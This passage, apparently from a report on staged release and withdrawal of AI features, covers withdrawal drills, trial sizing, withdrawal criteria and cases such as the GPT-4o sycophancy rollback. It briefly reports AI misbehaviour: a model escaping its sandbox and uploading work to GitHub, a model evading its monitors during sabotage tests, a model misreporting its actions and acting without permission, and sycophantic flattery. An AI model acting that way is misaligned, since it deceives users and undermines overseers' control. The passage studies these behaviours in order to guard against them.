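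Companies usually switch a feature on or off with a feature flag, a setting that running software checks before it uses a piece of code. Staff can turn a memory feature on for 5% of accounts, or off for all of them, without installing a new version. The company's servers should check the flag, because an old phone app might ignore it. If the software can't read the flag, a feature on trial should stay off.

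Flags can also cause accidents. O'Brien and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. US regulators later found that Knight had reused an old flag, which activated obsolete code on a server that had missed an update. Staff then removed the new code from the servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

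The fallback is whatever users get after the withdrawal. When OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it could return users to an earlier version. For memory, the fallback is the same model without notes. The company has to keep testing the model that way, because after months of being adjusted to work with notes, it might answer badly without them. For customers in critical services, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They add that an older model may have the same fault, in which case the company has to withdraw it too.

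A withdrawal drill tests all this by removing the feature. Staff measure the time from the order to withdraw the feature to its last use, search for anything left behind, and check that the fallback can handle the load. They should also practise restoring the feature, since a company that fears it can't do so will hesitate to withdraw it.

### Withdrawing the 90-day memory trial

In the invented memory trial, which runs from March 1 to May 29, one leaked detail is enough for withdrawal. Suppose reviewers confirm a leak on April 20. A workable sequence would be:

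1. Before launch, engineers build separate switches for saving and using notes, link every summary to its sources, and keep trial data out of training.
2. In late February, staff plant invented facts in test accounts, withdraw memory, and look for those facts in new conversations, summaries and indexes. The launch goes ahead only if the last use of a note comes within ten minutes of the order.
3. On March 1, users see the end date, the withdrawal criteria and a button that exports their notes as a readable file.
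4. On April 15, after warning the users concerned, the company withdraws memory from 1% of trial accounts for a day. The complaints give it an early measure of lock-in.
5. On April 20, the head of the safety team orders the withdrawal. Staff turn off both switches, reset open conversations and preserve the relevant logs in a restricted store.
6. The same day, the company tells all trial users what has happened and contacts anyone whose details leaked. The assistant goes on working without memory.
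7. Once investigators are sure that the notes page and export button are safe, users get 30 days to read and export their notes.
8. The company then deletes the notes, summaries and indexes, lets logs and backups expire on published dates, and searches again for the planted facts.

If there is no leak and no decision by the end of May 29, the expiry default switches memory off and the company begins at step 7. The pause before deletion keeps users from losing their notes overnight and keeps the company from destroying data over a false alarm. OpenAI used a similar pause when it made its dashboard for evaluating models read-only before the planned shutdown.

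### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users losing something they relied on is the removal of a whole model, GPT-4o. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and that their existing chats switched to the new model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, its interface for other programs.

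The next day Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had the warmth and creative support that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million in August 2025, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The share was presumably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since only paying users had been promised it. This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision, though business customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

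Two studies analysed the #keep4o protests, which users organised on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, made between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and about 13% described dependence on it for work. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

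Lai also found claims about users' rights in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% in posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", but there were only 31 such posts. Expressions of grief showed no clear link with loss of choice. This suggests that the manner of removal contributed to the political part of the protest, while the grief had other causes. However, this is a correlation between phrases in the same posts, and users who invoke their rights may be more likely to use words like "forced".

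*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited its style and the quality of its responses, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. About 11% cited personalised support or a shared history, which is the reason closest to a memory feature.

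The sorting is imperfect. Wu checked 200 posts by comparing a human coder's labels with the majority label from five models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The larger problem for both studies is that people who post under a protest hashtag are the most upset, so neither study can show what share of GPT-4o's users suffered, or for how long.

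### Replika and the loss of a companion

Replika is an app for talking to an AI companion, and about half of its users treat theirs as a romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide, and companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

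In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recruited 101 users through Replika forums on Reddit and asked them to rate eight relationships, including those with a close friend, a favourite brand and their Replika. Active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and they expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. In forum posts from before and after the change, the researchers found signs of mourning and worse mental health. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

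This fivefold increase followed a real change to the product, so it is stronger evidence than a survey about a hypothetical loss. But it still amounts to only about one post in 150, and the change may have altered who was posting. Replika is also marketed as a companion, so its users probably react more strongly than most people would to losing a feature of a work assistant.

Users also objected to smaller changes. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes "post-update blues" among Replika users, who found after routine updates that their companions had lost memories or seemed to have a new personality. De Freitas and colleagues explain that users react this way because they feel the original companion has gone. They cite research in which people judging whether someone was still the same person gave more weight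 to changes in morality or personality than to changes in memory. If this carries over to software, withdrawing memory while keeping the same model should upset users less than replacing the model.

### Whether notice and export reduce the harm

These cases support the view that removal itself harms some users, and that a company should count this harm before starting a trial. The harm doesn't show that the feature was good for them. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and that their campaign to save it was a symptom of the problem. OpenAI had said that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But users who depend on an assistant for comfort may be the ones a sudden withdrawal hurts most, so this criticism strengthens the case both for removing the feature and for removing it carefully.

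Notice seems to help people who need time to rebuild their work. OpenAI said users had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and it has since given 90 days' notice for one older model and 30 for another, according to its release notes. It promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would retire the remaining GPT-4o versions in the API on January 14, 2027, and it doesn't explain the shorter notice in its documentation.

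The evidence that notice reduces distress is much weaker. Posting about GPT-4o peaked around the February retirement, despite 15 days' warning. Posts don't measure distress, though, and the warning gave supporters time to organise. OpenAI's quick reversal in August had also shown them that protest could work. Notice also doesn't address the common complaint that no other model was equivalent.

Export has similar limits. Lai discusses research by Jaime Banks on the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, while others saw theirs as inseparable from the app and mourned them as dead. A file of notes helps the first group but does little for the second. Export should be more useful for an ordinary assistant's memory, because a saved list of allergies or writing preferences works equally well elsewhere.

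An end date announced at launch could do more than either, because users would know the terms before they came to rely on the feature. Neither GPT-4o's users nor Replika's had such a date, so their reactions may overstate the harm of ending a 90-day trial. However, people who expect to lose a memory feature may tell it less, which would make the trial less informative about long-term use. An emergency withdrawal would also come before the announced date, leaving users no time to prepare.

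Some of GPT-4o's supporters have asked for a more complete export. In October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). People could then keep the model without OpenAI having to run it. This approach might suit a model that a company retires because few people use it, but if the company withdrew the model because it was harmful, publishing the weights would permanently undo the withdrawal.

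## Choosing who gets the feature first, and for how long

Once a company can remove a feature, it has to decide how many people should try it first, and who they should be. Simple calculations show what a trial of a given size can rule out, which for rare harms is often less than the company would hope.

### Canary releases

Software engineers face a version of this problem with every update. Many large companies use a canary release, in which the new version gets a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%, and the old version handles the rest. Monitoring software compares the two on crashes, error messages and response times. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, the software sends its traffic back to the old one, often before an engineer has looked at the problem. Otherwise the share rises in steps until everyone has the new version.

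Engineers need the comparison because the old version sometimes fails too. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 requests and the new version fails twice. After 100,000 requests to each, engineers would see about 100 failures and 200, a difference far too large to be chance. After 1,000 requests to each, they would expect one failure and two, and could conclude almost nothing. A busy service handles 100,000 requests within minutes, so a canary release can be very short, though it should preferably run for a few days because a test lasting only an hour at noon in Paris would include few Americans.

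An AI company should assign whole users to the new version, not single requests. If memory worked on a random 1% of requests, nobody would build up a useful set of notes. If colleagues share a workspace, the company should assign the whole workspace, because otherwise staff without the feature will still see its effects.

A canary release works for faults that software can count. If an assistant reveals one user's illness to another, the reply looks normal and produces no error for software to count. A canary release therefore suits the first days of a trial, but after that the company also needs people to review conversations and ask users what went wrong.

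### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose 1,000 people use a feature ten times a day for 30 days, and none of those 300,000 sessions has an incident. The true incident rate could still be above zero. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/*n* when there are no incidents in *n* independent sessions. Here that is 1 in 100,000.

The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no incidents. If each session has probability *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* clean sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if the true rate were above 1 in 100,000, a trial of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of producing an incident.

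If the feature were released to everyone and used in 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 1,000 incidents daily. The real number might be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't show that. To bring the bound down to one incident a day, the company would need 300 million sessions without an incident. The 1,000 trial users would take about 82 years to produce that many, while a million users would take 30 days.

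The rule also applies only to incidents that somebody would notice. If reviewers would catch one leak in ten, the 300,000 sessions count as only 30,000, and the bound rises to 10,000 incidents a day. The data are still useful if one incident is found in the 300,000 sessions, since the upper bound on the rate is then about 1 in 63,000.

The requirement that sessions be independent is harder to meet. Someone who only asks for recipes tests the same small part of a memory feature 300 times. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies this rough correction to the same trial.

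| Similarity of one user's sessions (ρ) | Equivalent independent sessions | Upper bound on the rate | Possible incidents a day at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 75,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,700 | 1 in 3,200 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |

A company usually learns more by adding users to a trial than by running more sessions with the same users. Suppose a memory fault affects only people who share an account with a partner, who make up 1 in 1,000 users. A random group of 1,000 users has a 37% chance of including none of them, however long the trial lasts. With 3,000 users, the chance falls to 5%.

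The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote a malicious email to trick a dot. None of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate would be about 1 in 880. But they came from 100 chains of successive revisions, and if the attempts in a chain tend to fail together, the bound could be as high as 3%. In another test, misleading notifications caused no misbehaviour in 151 tasks, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2%. OpenAI cautions in the card that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

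### Volunteers, experts and random samples

These bounds apply to later users only if those users resemble the trial's volunteers, and often they don't. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company wanted pilot users who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and who had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups. It advised them to start with trusted sites and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. This sensibly protected people from a tool with known weaknesses, but the general public includes less careful users, such as people who open attachments without checking them and stay logged in to their bank accounts.

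A trial on careful users alone can greatly understate the incident rate after full release. Suppose careful users have an incident once in 100,000 sessions and everyone else has one once in 5,000. If careful users account for a fifth of sessions after the full release, the overall rate will be about 1 in 6,200, or 16 times the rate in the trial.

Giving the feature to a random sample of all users avoids this bias, but it exposes people to a risky feature they never asked for. A company can instead invite a random sample and record who declines. If only 30% accept, the results describe only that 30%, but the company knows how they differ from the rest in age, language or amount of use. It can then give the feature to a randomly chosen half of those who accept, and to the other half later. Any large difference between the halves is probably due to the feature, because both were equally keen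 to have it.

Experts find problems that ordinary users would miss. Before OpenAI released dots, its testers posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents. They found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information, so OpenAI changed the rules and retested some of the scenarios. Anthropic has found that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at inventing new attacks. However, experts search for the worst cases, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will be harmed. They are also unlikely to use an assistant as some ordinary users do, such as by confiding in it about a divorce for three months.

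Employees are convenient early users and can show how a feature handles real work. OpenAI replayed 5,000 requests from its employees' dots to measure how often an automatic reviewer would block them. But an AI company's staff know the product unusually well and may hesitate to discuss their health on a work account. A cautious company would start with experts, then add staff, then volunteers, and invite a random sample before deciding whether to keep the feature.

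### Harms that build slowly

A session count doesn't show how long a trial lasted. Ten thousand people who use a feature for three days produce as many sessions as 1,000 people who use it for 30. The rule of three gives the same bound for both, but nobody in the shorter trial has a month-old memory. If a harm takes 60 days to appear, a 30-day trial will miss it no matter how many people take part.

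Dependence is one possible slow harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of a chatbot and to different kinds of conversation, then collected more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Every group also had a chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. Even this careful study, similar in length and size to a 30-day trial, left open whether chatbot use causes dependence.

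Accumulated memory could also distort an assistant's answers, for instance by making it agree with the user too readily. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues, 2025) tested this using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The researchers gave models different kinds of background about a user and measured how often the models agreed with that user. Memory profiles, which summarise what a model has learned about someone, were linked to the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was small and the models are now old. Still, the result suggests that a 30-day trial could catch some of this distortion if the company measures agreement at the start and end, though it is weak evidence about the effect of two years of notes.

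Agents that keep working may have a similar problem. In another test of dots, OpenAI gave each agent a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same workspace. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without anyone telling it, so it had to work out the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations. Two data points aren't enough to show whether the rate would keep rising, but a busy agent could do a dozen tasks in a day, so even the longer test was short compared with months of use.

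In a different test, elapsed time alone had little effect on how often the model persisted with something a warning had prohibited. It did so in 17.2% of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a budget of a year. OpenAI cautions that the model did less in the one-year setting, which may explain the lower figure. Together, these tests suggest that a trial of an agent should track how many tasks each copy has done as well as the number of days.

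A company can study slow harms without making everyone wait a year for the feature. It can load test accounts with long invented histories, which would show how the model changes but not how people do. To study people, it can give a small group the feature months before anyone else and compare them with a similar group that doesn't have it. It should also report incidents by account age, because the overall average could look fine while the rate among the longest-standing users was climbing.

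### Deciding when to widen access

The rule of three also gives a rough guide to how fast access can grow. A company might expand to a larger group only if the upper bound on incidents in that group is no more than ten a day. Ten a day might be acceptable for wrong restaurant recommendations, but hardly for mistaken bank transfers.

1. The first 1,000 users complete 300,000 clean sessions in 30 days, which gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. At ten sessions each, 100,000 users would produce a million sessions a day and at most ten incidents, so the company can widen access to 100,000.
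2. Those users complete 30 million clean sessions in the next 30 days. The bound is now 1 in 10 million, so the company can widen access to 10 million users, who produce 100 million sessions a day.

The main advantage of widening access in steps is that if the true rate were as high as the first bound allowed, it would probably show up on the second group's first day. But the calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that reviewers catch everything. With a similarity of 0.01 between one user's sessions, the first 1,000 users would justify a second group of only about 25,000.

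The hypothetical 90-day memory trial could use the same steps, with 1,000 users from March 1 and 100,000 from March 31. By May 29, the second group would have completed 60 million sessions. If reviewers checked all of those sessions and found no leaks, the upper bound for a full release at 100 million sessions a day would be five leaks a day. But if they could check only 1% of the sessions, the bound would be 500 a day. Only the first 1,000 users would have had memory for the full 90 days, so any conclusion about slow harms would depend on them.

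Before the trial, a company should choose these numbers, set its rules for stopping early, and say who will be in each group. Otherwise the product team could count a month of use by careful volunteers as evidence about everyone.

### How AI companies have sized their trials

Releases have differed widely in who got access first and why others got it later. A limit on access is a test if good results would open the feature to everyone. It is a lasting restriction if access depends on who the user is, whatever the results. Some companies have also limited access because a feature was expensive to run.

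| Release | First users | Time before wider access | Main reason for widening | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 volunteers on the Max plan | About three months | Fewer successful test attacks | Test |
| OpenAI's Operator, later ChatGPT agent | US Pro subscribers | About six months | A new combined product | Test, by its "research preview" label |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers | No fixed period | Expanding defensive work | Lasting restriction |
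| Dots | Mainly Pro and Business Premium subscribers | 52 days to a test on the Plus plan, 64 to full Plus access | Lower running costs | Mostly a capacity limit |
| Claude Mythos | Selected organisations | About two months | Reaching more defenders | Lasting restriction |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days | Adjusted safeguards | Test for the standard version, lasting restriction for the version without cyber safeguards |

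Anthropic's browser pilot came closest to a trial with a measurable target. It began on August 26, 2025, and Anthropic measured safety with 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. About three months later, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, citing a new model and better safeguards. In a new test, an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. The original safeguards let through 7.6% to 11.1% of attacks, depending on the model. The new ones let through 1.4% to 2.4%, and Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

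These figures came from Anthropic's own attacks, not from the 1,000 users' experience. When Anthropic widened access, it didn't say how many incidents those users had had, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three to the pilot. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled predicting, two days before the pilot began, that browser extensions of this kind could never be safe. He did credit Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

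OpenAI has expanded access to its agents mainly by subscription plan. Operator, which used a web browser on its own, started in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. In July, OpenAI combined it with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent for Pro, Plus and Team Subscribers*, US customers on those three plans got it first, and OpenAI planned to add business and education customers later that summer. OpenAI is not known to have based either step on a public threshold.

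Dots followed a similar path. Ortiz reports that OpenAI cited efficiency improvements as the reason for expanding dots to the Plus plan, and that European users had waited longer because of regulatory approvals. OpenAI may also have studied safety data from the first users, but the reason it gave did not depend on whether dots had caused harm.

OpenAI briefly delayed wider access to GPT-6 Astra and placed a lasting restriction on its most advanced cyber abilities. After pausing some work on the model in August 2026, OpenAI released it first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for approved security workers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the wait frustrated other users, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. By September 29, Pro subscribers could use Astra through dots. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*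 (2026) said the most advanced cyber abilities would still be limited, going to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue, the programme's defensive tier. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* says customers need separate approval for that tier, so a good trial result wouldn't open it to everyone.

Google made a similar split on September 30, 2026, when it gave Gemini 4 Argon to members of its Fairwind Program, which serves defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies. These members were to receive a version without the usual cyber safeguards. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Google was still using early testers' feedback to adjust the safeguards for other users. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reported that Google released Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on October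 13, while adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind. Thirteen days may be enough to find a gap in a filter, but not to find harms that develop slowly. Google also can't learn much from security experts about how a teenager or a lonely pensioner would use the model.

An earlier Google release shows how easily the two kinds of limit can be confused. In July 2026, Google let some businesses preview CodeMender, a tool for repairing vulnerable code, for testing and evaluation only. At the same time, it reserved a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither selection criteria nor a general-release date for the model. Without those, outsiders couldn't tell whether giving governments and trusted partners access was the start of a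 wider release.

After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw such limited releases more as marketing than as a safety measure. The blog post *Staged release* argues that releasing models in stages adds little if a company already tests and monitors them well. But it also says that no company was doing everything else well at the time, and that staging would probably matter more once models approached dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber abilities suggests that models have reached that point.

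For a lasting restriction, keeping out unauthorised users matters more than limiting the number of authorised ones. By June 2026, Anthropic had widened access to its Mythos model to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Before that, members of a group on the chat service Discord had reached the model without permission by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

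## Writing the withdrawal criteria

Once a company has chosen its trial users, it has to decide which results would end the trial. A promise to withdraw the feature "if it proves unsafe" is too vague, because after the first leaked detail the product team could call it a one-off and the safety team could call it proof, without either breaking the promise. A good criterion specifies something countable, so the teams have little to argue about except whether the count is correct.

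### The six parts of a criterion

A usable criterion specifies a measure, a threshold, a time window, a data source, who does the measuring and what action is required. In the hypothetical memory trial, the rule about details the assistant should have forgotten has a measure and a threshold but lacks the other four. The product team could therefore average a bad week in April with a quiet March, sample only short conversations, review its own work, or respond to a poor result by adding a warning label.

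The table completes this criterion and adds one for tool use and one for autonomy. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real company would have to choose its own.

| Part | Memory | Tool use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Conversations that contain something the user had asked the assistant to forget | Sessions in which a browser agent takes an action that the user didn't request and can't reverse | Runs in which an agent exceeds its permissions or misreports what it did |
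| Threshold | More than 1 in 1,000 | A sequential test (explained below), with 1 in 10,000 acceptable and 3 in 10,000 unacceptable | More than 1 in 100, or a single run in which the agent escapes its restricted environment |
| Time window | Each calendar week | From the first session, with daily updates | The latest 2,000 sampled runs |
| Data source | A random sample of 14,000 conversations a week | Records of every action, plus users' reports | Complete records of the sampled runs, including any agents they started |
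| Who measures | Reviewers who report to the head of safety | The same reviewers, with an outside auditor repeating a tenth of the checks | An outside evaluator |
| Required action | Stop saving and using notes for all users within an hour | Block the browser tool for all users within ten minutes | Start no new runs, and stop current ones within ten minutes |

Defining the measure takes the most work. Suppose a user asks the assistant to forget her ex-husband, and a week later it mentions "your former partner". Reviewers need to know whether that counts as a failure, so the company should write down a few dozen borderline cases, with answers, before launch. Reviewing 14,000 conversations a week at two minutes each would also keep about a dozen people busy full time, and users would have to agree to let them read the chats.

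For autonomy, the natural unit to assess is the whole run. OpenAI described a long-running model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone checking each action separately might have found nothing wrong with most of that hour.

A company can choose a threshold the same way it decides when to widen access, by working backwards from the number of incidents it would accept each day. It may need one threshold for trivial lapses, such as recalling an old restaurant preference, and another for painful ones, such as mentioning a user's miscarriage.

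The developer can also estimate before release whether the feature is likely to cross the withdrawal threshold on its first day. OpenAI already estimates rates of disallowed content on prompts that resemble real traffic. According to AI Brief (2026), its "Deployment Simulation" method used about 1.3 million past conversations to predict how models would behave after launch, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the method predicted 2 incidents in 10,000 sessions, an error of that size would mean the true rate was about 1.3 or 3 in 10,000, and half of the errors were larger. These estimates are accurate enough for choosing a threshold, but they can't replace the trial.

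The data source may miss incidents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all tool use in the public version of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. That monitoring would be an obvious source of data for the second and third criteria, but OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A company can estimate what share of incidents its reviewers miss by planting invented ones in the sample. If the reviewers find 40 of 50, the company should multiply the number of real incidents they find by 1.25 before comparing it with the threshold.

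### The April 2025 GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had no such criterion in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

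The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

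Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and a small A/B test, and its experts tried the model by hand. The automated results looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees as saying that these users were also more likely to come back daily. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

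Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep the conversation going and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

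The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot's replies, such as one saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

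OpenAI made this withdrawal quickly, without a written criterion. But the flattery was easy to notice and funny to share, and a subtler fault might have lasted for months. A criterion based on user ratings wouldn't have helped, since the ratings were favourable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored well-written flattery above more accurate answers. To catch the fault, OpenAI would have needed to measure the model's agreement with users directly, for instance by having reviewers count how often it endorsed an obviously bad plan.

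The version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. It dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A company that writes withdrawal criteria should therefore test its fallback version against them before the trial starts.

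Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. For some updates, it also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give feedback before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice.

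Later measurements suggest progress on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy test scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer with GPT-5 among free users and 75% rarer among paying ones. OpenAI was measuring its own products, and it called the A/B figures preliminary. GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model more than three months after the rollback, with a sycophancy score nearly three times that of its replacement.

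Hill and Valentino-DeVries described nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. But the commercial pressure remained. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

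OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that the promise about behaviour has affected a launch. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. However, cancelling a model that nobody is using yet is much easier than withdrawing one from a billion people.

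### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A company running a trial will want to check the results often, but each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a fault. Suppose the memory feature's true rate of lapses is 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, and the company withdraws the feature if a weekly sample of 14,000 conversations contains 15 or more lapses. The sample will contain seven lapses on average, and chance alone will raise the count to 15 or more in only about 0.6% of weeks. But over 13 weekly checks, the probability of withdrawing a feature that meets the standard rises to about 7%.

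Clinical researchers have dealt for decades with the false positives that come from checking trial data repeatedly. They usually accept a 5% chance of concluding that a useless drug works. If they test the data at five evenly spaced points as they accumulate and apply the 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With 20 checks it is about 25%, and with unlimited checks a false positive is eventually certain.

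A stopping boundary keeps the total error at 5% by demanding stronger evidence at each check than a single check would need. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same standard every time. With five checks, each result must be one that chance would produce only 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is almost impossible to cross at the first check (0.0005%) and relaxes to about 4% by the last.

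The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires overwhelming evidence to stop a trial in its first weeks. This is a sensible way to avoid declaring an AI feature a success too early, but a company that used the same boundary for harm would ignore weaker early evidence that the feature was harmful. Many drug trials therefore use two boundaries and require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. This causes more false alarms, which is reasonable if withdrawing a safe feature and then restoring it does less damage than leaving a harmful one running.

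Large drug trials also have an independent monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each group while the sponsor and the treating doctors don't. The committee can recommend stopping before the data reach a boundary, or continuing after they do, if other evidence justifies it. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to prevent deaths. They randomised only patients whose heartbeats had already improved on the drugs. In 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, against 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

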